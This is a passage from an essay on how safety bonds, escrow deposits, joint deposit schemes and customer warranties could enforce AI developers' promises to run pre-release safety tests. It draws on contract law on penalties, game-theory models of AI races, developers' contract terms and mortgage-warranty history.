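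The regulator could instead multiply the loss by its probability. A chance of one in a thousand gives a bond of $10 billion, and one in a million gives $10 million. Nobody has the historical data needed to choose between those odds, which is why Perrings avoided probabilities, and the developer could fairly call either sum arbitrary. No deposit could repair mass death, and the people running the company would have far worse things to fear than losing the deposit.

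American oil law keeps worst-case sums manageable with a formula and a ceiling. For an offshore oil facility, the worst-case spill is roughly four times the estimated uncontrolled flow on the first day, and the required cover ranges from $10 million to $150 million. For ships, a schedule sets the cover by size and cargo. These sums are easy to calculate but can be far too low. According to Boyd, the first major ship spill under the current law caused $90 million of damage, but the ship was required to have only $10 million of cover. A similar schedule might work for limited AI harms, such as fraud or service failures.

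A bond on a developer's promise to run tests can be priced without estimating the cost of a catastrophe, because its size depends on how much the developer would gain by skipping the tests.

Deciding when to return a worst-case deposit would also be hard. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the model, which limits how long it can do new harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep copies and adapt them indefinitely. The developer could never prove that no harm would follow, so under Costanza and Perrings's rule it might never get its deposit back.

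### Paying for research or for good news

A refund could still encourage safety research, but much depends on its design. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability. If the ability is present, a thorough test finds it 80% of the time and a weak test finds it 10% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms, and each costs $20 million. The regulator sets a bond of $10 billion and halves it for a year after any clean result, which saves the developer $250 million.

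The weak test comes back clean 95% of the time, compared with 60% for the thorough one. The developer therefore does better by choosing the weak test, without falsifying anything, which is the bias Perrings feared.

The regulator could instead set the bond in proportion to the remaining chance of danger. The bond would start at $5 billion and rise to $10 billion if a test found the ability. A clean result on a thorough test would leave a 17% chance of danger and lower the bond to about $1.7 billion, while a clean result on a weak test would leave a 47% chance and lower it only to $4.7 billion. Averaged over good and bad results, the bond stays at $5 billion whichever test the developer runs.

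Favorable findings no longer pay on average, but neither does testing, unless the developer can act on bad news. Suppose it can remove a danger it finds for $100 million, after which the bond falls to $1.7 billion. That saves about $417 million in lock-up costs, or $317 million after paying for the repair. The thorough test offers this chance much more often:

| | Thorough test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
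| Chance of a clean result | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 17% | 47% |
| Average saving if any clean result halves a $10 billion bond | $150 million | $238 million |
| Average saving if the bond follows the remaining danger and the developer can fix what it finds | $127 million | $16 million |

Under the rule in the last row, the weak test is not worth its $20 million price. But the rule works only if the regulator knows how thorough the test was, which outsiders struggle to verify. The developer would save about $162 million on average by passing off a weak test as a thorough one, more than it would save by testing honestly.

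The regulator therefore needs testers that the developer does not choose. Perrings's plan to spend the interest on public research would help pay them. If a $5 billion deposit earned 4% a year, a tenth of the interest, or $20 million, would pay for one thorough test. Perrings also notes that moral hazard may exist on both sides. A regulator that kept a share of the interest would have more to spend when the bond was large, which would give it a reason to prefer alarming results. A testing fee that did not depend on the size of the bond would remove that incentive.

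## Money held in escrow, by one developer or by several

Costanza and Perrings wanted firms to put their deposits into an escrow account. Buyers and sellers of private companies routinely use such accounts, because a buyer may find out only after the sale that the sellers described the company wrongly.

### From deposit to release

In a company sale, the buyer pays part of the price to a custodian, usually a bank, instead of to the sellers. The money stands behind the sellers' statements about the company, such as a statement that it has paid its taxes. A typical escrow then runs as follows:

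1. The buyer deposits the money on the day of the sale, and an escrow agreement tells the custodian whom to pay and when.
2. A buyer that discovers a false statement sends a claim, with an amount, before the escrow period ends.
3. If the sellers accept the claim or miss the deadline for objecting, the custodian pays the buyer.
4. If the sellers object, the custodian keeps the disputed amount until both sides send it joint instructions or a court or arbitrator rules.
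5. When the period ends, the custodian gives the sellers everything that nobody has claimed.

The custodian only follows the agreement. If the two sides disagree, it holds the money until they settle or an adjudicator decides.

SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after a sale, publishes figures from its own deals. *Study* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that 88% of the private-company sales it handled in 2025 had an escrow or a similar holdback. The median amount was 10% of the price, or 2.8% if the parties had also bought insurance against false statements. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From SRS Acquiom's 2024 M&A Deal Terms Study* reports that buyers had a median of 12 months to make claims over the sellers' statements. In sales of up to $50 million, the median was 15 months, according to SRS Acquiom's *July 2026 M&A Insights Newsletter* (2026).

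Buyers' claims on escrows are common but mostly small. SRS Acquiom's *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* (2024) covers more than 850 company sales whose escrows closed between mid-2022 and mid-2024. Buyers made at least one claim in 28% of them, and the median claim over a false statement was for 5% of the escrow. Disputed claims took a median of 5.6 months to resolve. Claims about liabilities that the sellers had not disclosed took 14 months, the longest of any kind. A court or arbitrator gave a final decision in only 3.7% of the sales with claims.

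These escrows can be small partly because the buyer owns the company after the sale and can read its tax files and contracts, which gives the buyer a good chance of finding a false statement. Nobody takes possession of an AI developer's testing records in this way.

A claim that froze a $2.2 billion deposit for 5.6 months after its planned release date would cost the developer about $52 million, even if the claim failed. Anyone with the right to make a claim could therefore threaten one to extract a concession. The agreement could reduce this danger by freezing only the disputed amount and making a losing claimant pay for the delay.

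### Cash or a surety's promise

Cash in escrow protects the beneficiary from the developer's bankruptcy. In 1869 a railroad company promised Rhode Island it would finish a new line by the start of 1872. It gave the state a $100,000 bond, backed by a City of Boston certificate for the same amount, payable on demand. The company went bankrupt in 1870 without building the line. The people collecting its assets for creditors sued to get the money back, but the U.S. Supreme Court awarded it to Rhode Island in *Clark v. Barnard* (1883).

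An escrow custodian, unlike a surety, has no reason to check the developer beforehand. Holding cash in escrow therefore makes the penalty more certain but does not raise p, the chance of detection.

A developer could combine escrow with a surety bond, for example by depositing $500 million in cash and buying a bond for the other $1.7 billion. If the bond were priced at construction rates, the premium and the cost of locking up the cash would total $34 million to $76 million a year, compared with $111 million for depositing the full $2.2 billion. A regulator could also take the cash without endangering the surety, so it might be more willing to act on a moderate breach.

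### Who should receive the forfeited money

A false claim is more tempting when the recipient can collect a larger share of the money. If a rival had to spend $5 million on a claim and could collect the whole $2.2 billion, it would break even by winning once in 440 attempts, so even very weak claims would be worth filing. If it could collect only 5% of the money, it would have to win about once in 22 attempts to break even.

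| Recipient | Reason to make a false claim | Reason to look for a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A large customer could threaten a claim to get a lower price | Weak, because each gets a small share and sees little of the testing |
| Victims | Strong after an accident | None before an accident, and a skipped test may never cause one |
| The state | Strong if the agency that brings claims keeps the money | Strong for the same agency |
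| A rival | Very strong, because it also damages a competitor | Strong, and its staff understand the tests |
| A charity | Weak, unless the charity can bring claims itself | Weak |
| Nobody | None from the money itself | None from the money itself |

The website Extinction Bounties proposes heavy fines for dangerous AI research, with each fine going to whoever first exposes the violation. These rewards would attract both honest and dishonest informants.

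The state's general budget is probably the best of these recipients, as long as the agency that brings claims does not depend on the proceeds. The agency would then need a fixed budget for inspections, since it would earn nothing by finding a breach. A fund for people harmed by AI products would have a similar effect and a clearer purpose. It would also keep the victims out of the decision about whether the developer had broken its promise.

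Destroying the money removes the financial motive most completely, but it creates a legal problem because courts are most willing to enforce payments that compensate someone.

### Why courts refuse to enforce penalties

A court may apply the rule against penalties and refuse to let any of these recipients have the money. The rule began with the penal bond, whose history two judges traced in the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). By the early 16th century, English people often secured a promise with a second promise, made under seal, to pay a fixed sum. The second promise lapsed if they kept the first. If they broke the first, the holder of the bond could sue for the whole sum without proving any loss, even if the sum was much larger than the loss.

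The common-law courts enforced these bonds as written. The courts of equity, a separate system that could soften harsh results, treated a bond only as security and stopped the holder from collecting on it if the other side paid the actual damages, interest and costs. Parliament passed laws in 1696 and 1705 that brought this approach into the common-law courts, and by the end of the 18th century those courts required holders to prove their damages. A safety bond that makes a developer forfeit $2.2 billion for a skipped test, without proof of loss, closely resembles the bonds that equity refused to enforce in full.

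Penal bonds then fell out of use, and courts applied the rule to ordinary contract terms that fixed a payment for breach. Courts enforced the payment if it was a genuine advance estimate of the damages, but struck it down if it was out of proportion to any likely loss. If they struck it down, the injured party could still claim ordinary damages.

Section 356 of the *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, lets parties fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Its separate rule for bonds makes a penalty unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss caused when the bond's condition is not met. The first Restatement similarly limited recovery on a penal bond to the harm proved, a rule that one side relied on in *Fidelity & Deposit Co. of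 Maryland v. Walker*.

Calling the sum something other than a penalty does little to make it enforceable. In *Bignall v. Gould* (1886), a private bond described its $10,000 sum as "liquidated damages", the legal term for damages agreed in advance, but the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as a penalty and allowed only nominal damages.

Handing over money in advance does not guarantee that the recipient can keep it. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that a forfeited deposit can be a penalty, and described an earlier case from Jamaica in which a seller of land kept a 25% deposit when 10% was customary. The judges in that case refused to let the seller keep the larger deposit without special circumstances to justify it. A California court likewise refused to let a seller keep a "non-refundable" deposit when it had lost nothing, according to Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses*.

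English law is now more permissive of large sums. Makdessi, the founder of a Middle Eastern advertising group, sold part of it to Cavendish and agreed not to compete. If he broke that agreement, he would lose any later installments of the price, worth up to about $44 million to him, and Cavendish could buy his remaining shares cheaply. He argued that both terms were penalties.

The court asked whether the terms imposed a burden "out of all proportion" to Cavendish's legitimate interest in the seller keeping the agreement. That interest could go beyond compensation, but it could not be simply to punish him. The court presumed that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power could best judge what was legitimate. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Judgement*, it upheld both terms, partly because one of them was really a price adjustment. In the same judgment, described in Litigation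 Letter's *Supreme Court curtails doctrine of penalty clauses*, the court upheld an £85 parking charge even though the company that collected it had lost nothing when the driver overstayed.

### Whether a $2.2 billion forfeiture would survive

The $2.2 billion forfeiture probably would not be enforceable under an ordinary American contract. The sum is calculated from the developer's gain and the chances of detection and error, not from anyone's loss. The beneficiary could point out that harm from a skipped test is hard to prove, which favors an agreed sum under section 356, but it would still have to show that $2.2 billion was a reasonable forecast of its own loss. If a court allowed only the actual loss, the forfeiture might shrink to the cost of running the missing tests late.

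The beneficiary would have a better argument in England. A government has a legitimate interest in learning whether a model is dangerous before the public gets it, and later compensation cannot replace that warning. It could also argue that a smaller sum would not ensure that the tests are done, because breaches are so hard to detect. The developer would reply that a charge of more than five times its gain is punishment. The outcome is hard to predict, since neither the case about a parking charge nor the one about a share sale worth tens of millions is a close precedent.

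### Ways around the rule

A law that requires the bond gives the strongest basis for collecting the full sum without proof of loss. In *Clark v. Barnard*, nobody proved that Rhode Island or its residents had lost anything because the railroad wasn't completed. The U.S. Supreme Court still awarded the full $100,000, because the legislature had required the bond and the sum was in effect a statutory penalty. In *United States v. Dieckerhoff* (1906), the Court let the government collect a customs bond for double the value of an imported package, again without proof of loss.

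Without a statute, a public body is in a much weaker position. In *City of Rye v. Public Service Mut. Ins. Co* (1974), the city had required developers to post a $100,000 bond to ensure that they finished six apartment buildings. The developers were more than 500 days late, at an agreed charge of $200 a day, so the city claimed the whole bond. The New York Court of Appeals refused to award the money because the city's likely loss, mainly extra time for its inspectors, was minimal or speculative. The court also said that a statutory penalty would undoubtedly have been valid.

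Whether a single breach forfeits the whole bond depends on the wording of the statute. In *Lyman v. Perlmutter* (1901), a liquor seller who had posted a $500 bond committed an offense with a $50 penalty. The law let the state sue for the whole bond after one breach, and the New York Court of Appeals awarded all of it. The judges thought this would also make sureties more careful about whom they backed. A law on AI safety bonds would have to make the full sum, or a stated share of it, due on one proven breach regardless of loss. The developer could still argue that the forfeiture breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines, since it would be 2,200 times California's maximum fine.

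A damages estimate agreed in advance works only if it describes a real loss. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions* takes its test from *Priebe & Sons v. United States*, a 1947 Supreme Court case that required the agreed sum to be a fair attempt to set compensation for the expected loss. The Court refused to enforce the sum against a supplier of dried eggs that had missed its inspection deadline but had the eggs ready when the government wanted them. A developer that missed a test deadline but finished before release would have a similar defense, and one that skipped the test entirely could also argue that no loss had followed.

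The English *Dunlop* case (1915) is more favorable to a scheme that protects many people at once. A tire maker charged a garage £5 for every tire sold in breach of their contract, including tires sold below the list price. One such sale cost the maker nothing directly, but widespread undercutting would have damaged its distribution system, and the judges upheld the charge. A regulator could similarly argue that every skipped test weakens public trust in all the developers it supervises. It would still need figures for that harm, which might support a forfeiture in the tens or hundreds of millions more easily than one in the billions.

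The contract could use a conditional payment instead of a promise, letting the developer release an untested model as long as it paid $2.2 billion. In English law, a payment that doesn't depend on a breach cannot be a penalty, but judges look at the substance of the arrangement and not its label. Australia's highest court went further in 2012 and held that a sum can be a penalty even if nobody has broken a contract, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that extension. A conditional payment would also be worse for the public, because the developer would no longer be promising to run the tests and could pay to skip them without breaking its word.

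### Deposits by several developers at once

So far, one developer has staked money on its own, and its rivals could use the four weeks it spent testing to get ahead. If they all posted deposits under a common rule, no developer would give the others that advantage by following the rule.

Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, designed a deposit scheme for problems like climate treaties, where no authority can punish countries that break their word. Each player decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral fund. If anyone doesn't pay, the fund returns all the deposits and each player does as it likes. If everyone pays, the players then choose how much to contribute to the public good, and those that contribute less than their agreed share lose their deposits.

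Let a be the cost of a unit of contribution to the player that makes it, and b the benefit of that unit to each player. The model assumes that a is greater than b, so contributing alone is a losing move, but that every player gains if all contribute their agreed shares. A player that contributes its full share, c, loses (a − b)c compared with contributing nothing. It therefore keeps its word if its deposit, d, satisfies

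d > (a − b)c.

Once everyone has paid such a deposit, each player does best by contributing, whatever the others do. Paying the deposit is also safe, because the fund returns it if anyone else does not pay one.

Suppose there are five AI developers, and running the tests costs each of them $400 million. Each developer that tests provides a benefit of $150 million to every one of the five, including itself, because a disaster at one would hurt demand for them all. If nobody tests, nobody gains anything. If all five test, each gets $750 million of benefit for its $400 million, a net gain of $350 million. A developer that skips the tests while the other four run them gets $600 million, so it gains an extra $250 million by cheating.

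With perfect detection, any deposit above $250 million would be enough. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.02, each developer has to deposit about $1.4 billion. The expected wrongful loss and a year's lock-up would cost it about $97 million, so each of the five would have a net gain of $253 million from joining if the other four have joined.

*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) gives a fuller version of the model and adds two practical limits. First, if the fund keeps a small fee from every deposit, staying out also becomes a stable outcome, because no player wants to pay the fee if it expects another to refuse. Developers could avoid this by signing first and moving the money only once everyone has signed. Second, each player must be able to afford both its contribution and its deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting a large task into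 smaller steps and returning the deposits after each one, which for developers could mean a separate deposit for each release.

### A model of an AI race

Gerber and Wichardt assume that everyone agrees on what is desirable. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead models a race in which taking risks is sometimes better for the racers as a group. Two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s, but may lose everything it wins in a disaster.

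Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects to gain by being unsafe as long as that chance is below 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each has an incentive to be unsafe.

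Before racing, the two can agree to be safe and to accept a sanction for cheating. The sanction reduces the cheat's speed, and either the rival or an outside institution can impose it. If the rival does, it also slows down a little. The model has five strategies:

- A developer commits and is safe if its rival commits too, but never punishes.
- It behaves in the same way but punishes a rival that cheats.
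- It commits and then cheats.
- It refuses to commit and takes risks openly.
- It refuses to commit but is safe anyway.

Han and colleagues modeled a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the most successful strategies. When the chance of disaster is low, developers that openly take risks prevail. In the lower part of the middle range, those that pledge to be safe and punish pledge-breakers prevail, and at higher risk the ones that are always safe take over. Pledges most clearly reduce unsafe behavior, compared with punishment alone, when punishing greatly harms the punisher. When punishing is effective and does the punisher little harm, punishing every unsafe developer, including those that made no promise, suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers, a problem that voluntary pledges avoid.

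The result supports conditional promises. If one developer refuses to commit, a rival that was ready to commit also takes risks, so refusing brings no easy advantage. Gerber and Wichardt's fund has the same effect when it returns everyone's deposit if one party refuses.

The result is much weaker as an argument for letting developers stay out. In this model, the only harm from a disaster is that the reckless developer loses its winnings, and the public is left out. With s at 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster would be worth taking under the model. If a disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, safety would become better for everyone at a much lower chance of disaster.

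The sanction is also easier to apply than a forfeiture. Han and colleagues assume that a developer can see that its rival was unsafe in the previous round, whereas outsiders cannot see that a test was skipped. Slowing a cheat also takes away some of the lead it gained by cheating, which a forfeiture does not, so a joint agreement might do well to delay the cheat's next release as well as take its money.

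### Holdouts, competition law and silence

Returning all the deposits after one refusal gives any single developer a veto. A company that cares little about the industry's reputation, or that believes it is about to win the race, could use this veto to stop the scheme or demand payment for joining. The five developers could instead let the agreement take effect with fewer members. The following figures use the same invented numbers and subtract the $97 million cost of each member's deposit:

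| Developers that join and test | Net result for each member | Net result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$47 million | $450 million |
| 4 | $103 million | $600 million |
| 5 | $253 million | – |

The agreement would be worthwhile with only four members, so setting the minimum at four would let it go ahead if one developer refused to join. But each developer would then have a reason to refuse, hoping that the others would join. Staying out would be less attractive if governments bought only from members.

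Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may be restricting competition, whatever their motive. The £5 charge in the *Dunlop* case enforced a rule that kept tire prices up, and the UK Supreme Court observed that this rule, then lawful, would now be unlawful. An agreement to run certain tests seems easier to defend than one that fixes release dates, though it would still slow every member by about four weeks. The developers would have a stronger legal position if a legislature set the rule and required the deposits. Legislation would also help with the rule against penalties and cover holdouts within the legislature's jurisdiction.

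The members may also prefer not to accuse one another, even if the other four would share a forfeited deposit and get about $347 million each. A developer that had skipped tests itself would risk a counter-accusation and the loss of its own $1.4 billion deposit, and a scandal at one company could bring stricter regulation for all of them. If most members had something to hide, everyone might stay silent, and p would fall toward zero however large the reward.

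Gerber and Wichardt suggest making each depositor prove that it contributed. A developer would then get its money back only when an independent reviewer certified the tests, so the scheme would not need an accuser. But an honest developer with untidy records might fail to get the certificate. If this arrangement raised p to 0.6 and q to 0.1, the necessary deposit would fall to $500 million and its yearly cost to $75 million. If p rose only to 0.3 and q still rose to 0.1, each developer would have to deposit $1.25 billion at a yearly cost of about $188 million, nearly double the original $97 million.

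## Warranties to customers

The five developers in the joint deposit scheme had reasons not to accuse one another. A customer has fewer reasons not to accuse the seller, since it has paid for the product and has no skipped tests to hide. A warranty gives the customer its own claim against the seller, and the seller doesn't have to lock up any money in advance.

### Why a good product is cheaper to guarantee

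Michael Spence showed in 1977 that when many sellers compete, the makers of better products can offer more generous warranties. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, explains the mechanism. To illustrate, suppose two makers sell pumps that buyers cannot tell apart. The better maker spends $100 on each pump, and 2% of its pumps break. Its rival spends $90, and 20% break. Each broken pump costs the buyer $200.

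Without warranties, the rival sells at $90 and takes the whole market. If each maker has to pay w dollars for every pump that breaks, the better maker's average cost is 100 + 0.02w and the rival's is 90 + 0.2w. The two are equal when w is about $56. With any larger warranty the better maker can undercut its rival, and with a full $200 warranty its pump costs $104 against $130. An advertisement can't do this, because the maker of bad pumps can copy it for free. (The bond that separated honest developers from bluffers relied on the same difference in expected cost.)

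In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) concluded that a seller with no rivals and no repeat customers could not hide poor quality from buyers who reason carefully. Suppose a seller who cannot lie says only that a closed box contains at least six apples. Buyers should assume that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more.

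Some kinds of quality, such as how well a factory has built a car, are too hard to describe or check. But anyone can see that a car has broken down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. A buyer with full cover doesn't need to know how often the car fails. If the seller offers only partial cover, buyers should suspect that it expects to pay out often, and should refuse the deal.

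Grossman's argument requires that buyer and seller can both observe the warranted quality after the sale. He contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". The hypothetical AI developer's promise to test at full effort resembles the second. Economists call a quality that buyers may be unable to judge even after using the product a credence property. A developer's internal testing is a credence property for nearly every customer. According to Wehrt, warranties control the qualities that buyers discover through use, and usually only those they discover before the warranty expires.

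Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, questions another assumption in models like Spence's, that every buyer with a valid claim makes it. If only one in ten of these buyers claims, the full warranty adds $4 to the cost of the bad pump instead of $40. The bad pump then costs $94 and the good one about $100, so the seller of the bad pump can again charge less. Few customers would ever claim over a skipped safety test, for reasons the draft warranty below makes clear.

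Warranties on AI models are also difficult because all of a developer's customers use the same model. Wehrt notes that the theory mostly concerns flaws that affect only some units of a product. A design flaw affects every unit, and a seller that knows about one won't offer a warranty against it. If a developer's testers missed a dangerous ability, it would be present for every customer. The claims would arrive together, and the developer could not cover them with revenue from sound units.

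### When the customer can also cause the failure

Grossman assumed that buyers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, dropped this assumption and explained why most warranties cover only part of a loss. If a failure costs the buyer L and the warranty pays w, the seller bears w and the buyer bears L − w. Each side takes the right amount of care only if it bears the whole loss, but they cannot both bear all of it.

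Suppose that a business uses an AI system whose failure would cost it $100,000. Either side can cut the chance of failure by 10 percentage points for $2,500 or by 20 points for $10,000, since each further point costs more than the last. Neither can see how careful the other is, so each spends only what saves it money:

| Share of the loss that the warranty pays | Seller cuts the risk by | Customer cuts the risk by | Joint gain after costs |
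|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 20 points | $10,000 |
| Half | 10 points | 10 points | $15,000 |
| All | 20 points | 0 points | $10,000 |

If both sides cut the risk by 20 points, the joint gain would be $20,000, but no warranty achieves that. The best one pays half the loss. Partial cover is generally best, though the exact share depends on how much each side can reduce the risk. *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) uses the same reasoning to explain why cover usually shrinks as a product ages.

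Business customers of AI developers have a lot of influence over what goes wrong, because they write the instructions, connect the model to their own data and decide whether a person checks its work. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, users of its agents decide what access and authority to give them and are responsible for the actions the agents take. A developer that fully guaranteed results would pay for its customers' carelessness as well as its own mistakes.

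This objection does not apply to a promise about testing. No customer can cause a developer to skip a test, so a warranty covering the testing process could pay in full without making customers careless. But customers can't see when the developer has broken the promise.

### What developers' contracts promise in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contained almost no warranties from the company. OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its business agreement. A newer version of that agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

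| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer warrants | That it has authority to make the contract, and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules | That the services will match their documentation in all material respects |
| What it disclaims | That the service or its outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors | That the service will meet the customer's expectations or that its content will be accurate |
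| Limit on what it owes | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The customer's payments for the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the limit | Intellectual-property indemnity | Indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct |

By Grossman's reasoning, customers should take such broad disclaimers as a sign that the outputs are sometimes wrong. Anthropic openly acknowledges this by requiring its customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them.

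Neither contract contains a warranty about safety testing. Anthropic names several other documents as part of its contract, including its usage policy and data processing addendum, but not its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A customer might still have an indirect argument. Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to its provision of the service, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. If a developer with the same clause in its contracts skipped a test that its framework required, a customer could argue that the developer had broken the contract as well as the statute. The developer would reply that SB 53 governs how it manages catastrophic risks, not how it serves a particular customer. I think this reply is fairly strong. Even a customer that overcame it would have to show a loss, and its damages could not include lost profits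 or exceed a year's fees.

The exception for willful misconduct in OpenAI's agreement could matter more. A developer that deliberately skipped a test and then told its customers it had run the test would have trouble relying on a liability cap with that exception. But the customer would first need a contractual promise about testing, and neither developer gives one.

### Copyright indemnities

Developers have been much more generous about copyright. Between September and November 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced that they would protect business customers from copyright claims over AI outputs. Anthropic's promise took effect for customers of its programming interface on January 1, 2024, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

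If someone sues an Anthropic customer, claiming that the customer's paid use of the service or the resulting outputs infringe intellectual property, Anthropic defends the case and pays any judgment, or any settlement it has approved. The indemnity also covers claims about Anthropic's training data. The cap on liability does not apply, so the indemnity could cost Anthropic far more than the customer paid.

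A lawsuit works well as a trigger for payment because anyone can see that it has been filed, and the court decides whether infringement occurred and sets the amount owed. The customer doesn't have to inspect the training data. The developer thus takes financial responsibility for an internal decision, its choice of data, by tying payment to an external event.

The exceptions mostly concern the customer's behavior, as Cooper and Ross's work would suggest. OpenAI won't pay if the customer knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe, ignored the filters or citation tools that OpenAI provided, altered the output, or had no right to use the material it submitted. Two other exceptions cover trademark claims and content from third parties.

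When a developer skips a safety test, there is usually no plaintiff. A developer could promise to cover claims against its customers when a model causes harm that the tests listed in the warranty would have caught. The harm that triggers payment would be visible, but the developer would pay only after an accident, and the parties would have to argue about what a test that nobody ran would have found. The developer could also skip the tests on a harmless model without paying anything.

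### Guarantees with an insurer behind them

Some insurers will back a promise about how well an AI product works. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered such cover since 2018. The seller promises its customer a measurable level of performance, such as a maximum error rate, and the insurer pays if the model falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling insurer-backed warranties on AI products in 2023, and in 2025 it launched liability cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London. As an example of what could trigger a payout, its chief executive described a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

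The error rate is a claim about outcomes, and both sides can measure it on an agreed set of test questions without knowing how the developer built the model. But measuring only those outcomes makes this kind of guarantee a poor fit for dangerous-capability tests, because a model that can help someone make a weapon may still answer a bank's customers perfectly.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in San Francisco in 2025, examines companies' processes somewhat more closely. It publishes a standard for AI agents and has auditors test companies against it, so a company that wants cover has to let someone look at its safeguards. The insurance still pays when an agent causes a loss, not when a company neglects its safeguards. At launch, AIUC offered cover of up to $50 million, an eighth of what the invented developer gains by skipping its tests.

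Insurance also weakens the commitment, because an insurer, unlike a surety, does not recover its payouts from the developer. The developer pays only its deductible and any increase in later premiums.

### Breach warranties on security software

Sellers of security software face a problem similar to that of AI developers. Their product seems to work until someone attacks the customer, and even then the cause may be unclear. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) traces warranties against security failures to 2014, when vendors began promising to pay customers if the product failed to prevent an incident.

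Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties*, searched for such warranties online and analyzed the terms of 15. Ten paid only for the repair or replacement of defective hardware or software. The other five paid for some consequences of an attack. Four of these covered the customer's own costs, such as notifying its customers and hiring investigators, and one covered only ransom payments. The limits ranged from $10,000 to $5 million. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by outsiders.

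The five broader warranties also had large exceptions. A backup company excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A company that reviewed source code covered only attacks that used vulnerabilities already on a public list. A monitoring company paid only for attacks by the most sophisticated groups, which Woods and Moore find strange, because simpler attacks are presumably easier to detect. Most of the warranties that imposed duties on the buyer, such as proper maintenance, described those duties vaguely. One vendor protected itself more directly by requiring customers to give up control of the software's settings.

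Woods and Moore conclude that these warranties transfer too little risk to show which products are good. They still find the warranties useful, because the exclusions reveal a product's limits and stop vendors from exaggerating. This benefit could carry over to AI, since a developer that had to list the tests it warranted would also reveal which ones it was unwilling to warrant.

According to Coalition, CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the security company had paid no claims in the four years since it introduced its warranty. Coalition takes this as evidence that such warranties are largely marketing, but it sells competing insurance. The record could also mean that the product worked, or that customers did not think a claim was worth the trouble. The number of claims alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the same would be true if an AI developer's testing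 warranty never paid out.

### Mortgage sellers and their underwriting rules

The largest use of warranties of a process was in the American mortgage market. Before 2008, banks put thousands of home loans at a time into trusts and sold investors the right to the repayments. Investors could not examine every borrower's file, so the bank that arranged the deal, called the sponsor, warranted facts about the loans. It often warranted that the lenders had followed their own underwriting rules on matters such as the borrower's income and debts.

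If a loan breached a warranty in a way that materially hurt the investors, the sponsor had to correct the problem or buy the loan back from the trust, usually for the unpaid balance plus interest. Most contracts made this the only remedy. One strength of the remedy was that it returned investors roughly to where they would have been without the bad loan, so it did not resemble a penalty.

Few investors looked for breaches while house prices were rising, because a borrower in difficulty could usually refinance or sell. When prices fell and borrowers defaulted, investors hired specialists to check the loan files against the rules. A deal could contain thousands of loans, so the specialists examined samples. In 2013 a federal judge in New York accepted a sample of 800 loans as proof in a suit by the bond insurer Assured Guaranty against Flagstar Bank, and awarded the insurer about $90 million.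 In 2022 New York's highest court made large claims harder by ruling that a trustee had to identify the individual loans in its demand before suing over them.

The same court had already imposed a strict time limit in *ACE Securities Corp. v. DB Structured Products* (2015). The sponsor, part of Deutsche Bank, had completed the sale on March 28, 2006. Two investors sued exactly six years later, on the last day New York allowed for contract claims, and the trustee took over the case that September. The court held that the six years ran from the day of the sale, even if nobody could have known about the breach, because the warranties were true or false on that day. It rejected the trustee's argument that the sponsor committed a new breach when it refused to buy back the loans. The investors' filing on the last day did not save the claim because they had sued before the sponsor's time to respond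 was up.

In 2018 the court refused to enforce a contract term that would have delayed the start of the six years. A developer's statement that it tested a model before release is also true or false on a particular day, so under New York law a customer could be too late to sue if a former employee revealed the truth much later. The two sides could not have prevented this by agreeing to a longer period in the original contract.

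Sponsors eventually paid billions of dollars. Bank of America agreed in 2011 to pay $8.5 billion over 530 trusts created by Countrywide, a lender it had bought, and JPMorgan agreed in 2013 to pay $4.5 billion over 330 trusts. The Countrywide payment was about 2% of the loans' original total of about $424 billion. Some of the lenders that made the worst loans had gone bankrupt by then and paid little or nothing.

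The warranties compensated some investors but did not make lenders follow their rules. Sponsors had no money set aside, and while prices rose they had little reason to expect that anyone would check. Investors could recover money afterward because each loan had a file, there were written rules to compare it with, and they could use missed payments to decide which loans to examine. An AI developer's customers would have no comparable sign that it had skipped a test.

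### A testing warranty for the invented developer

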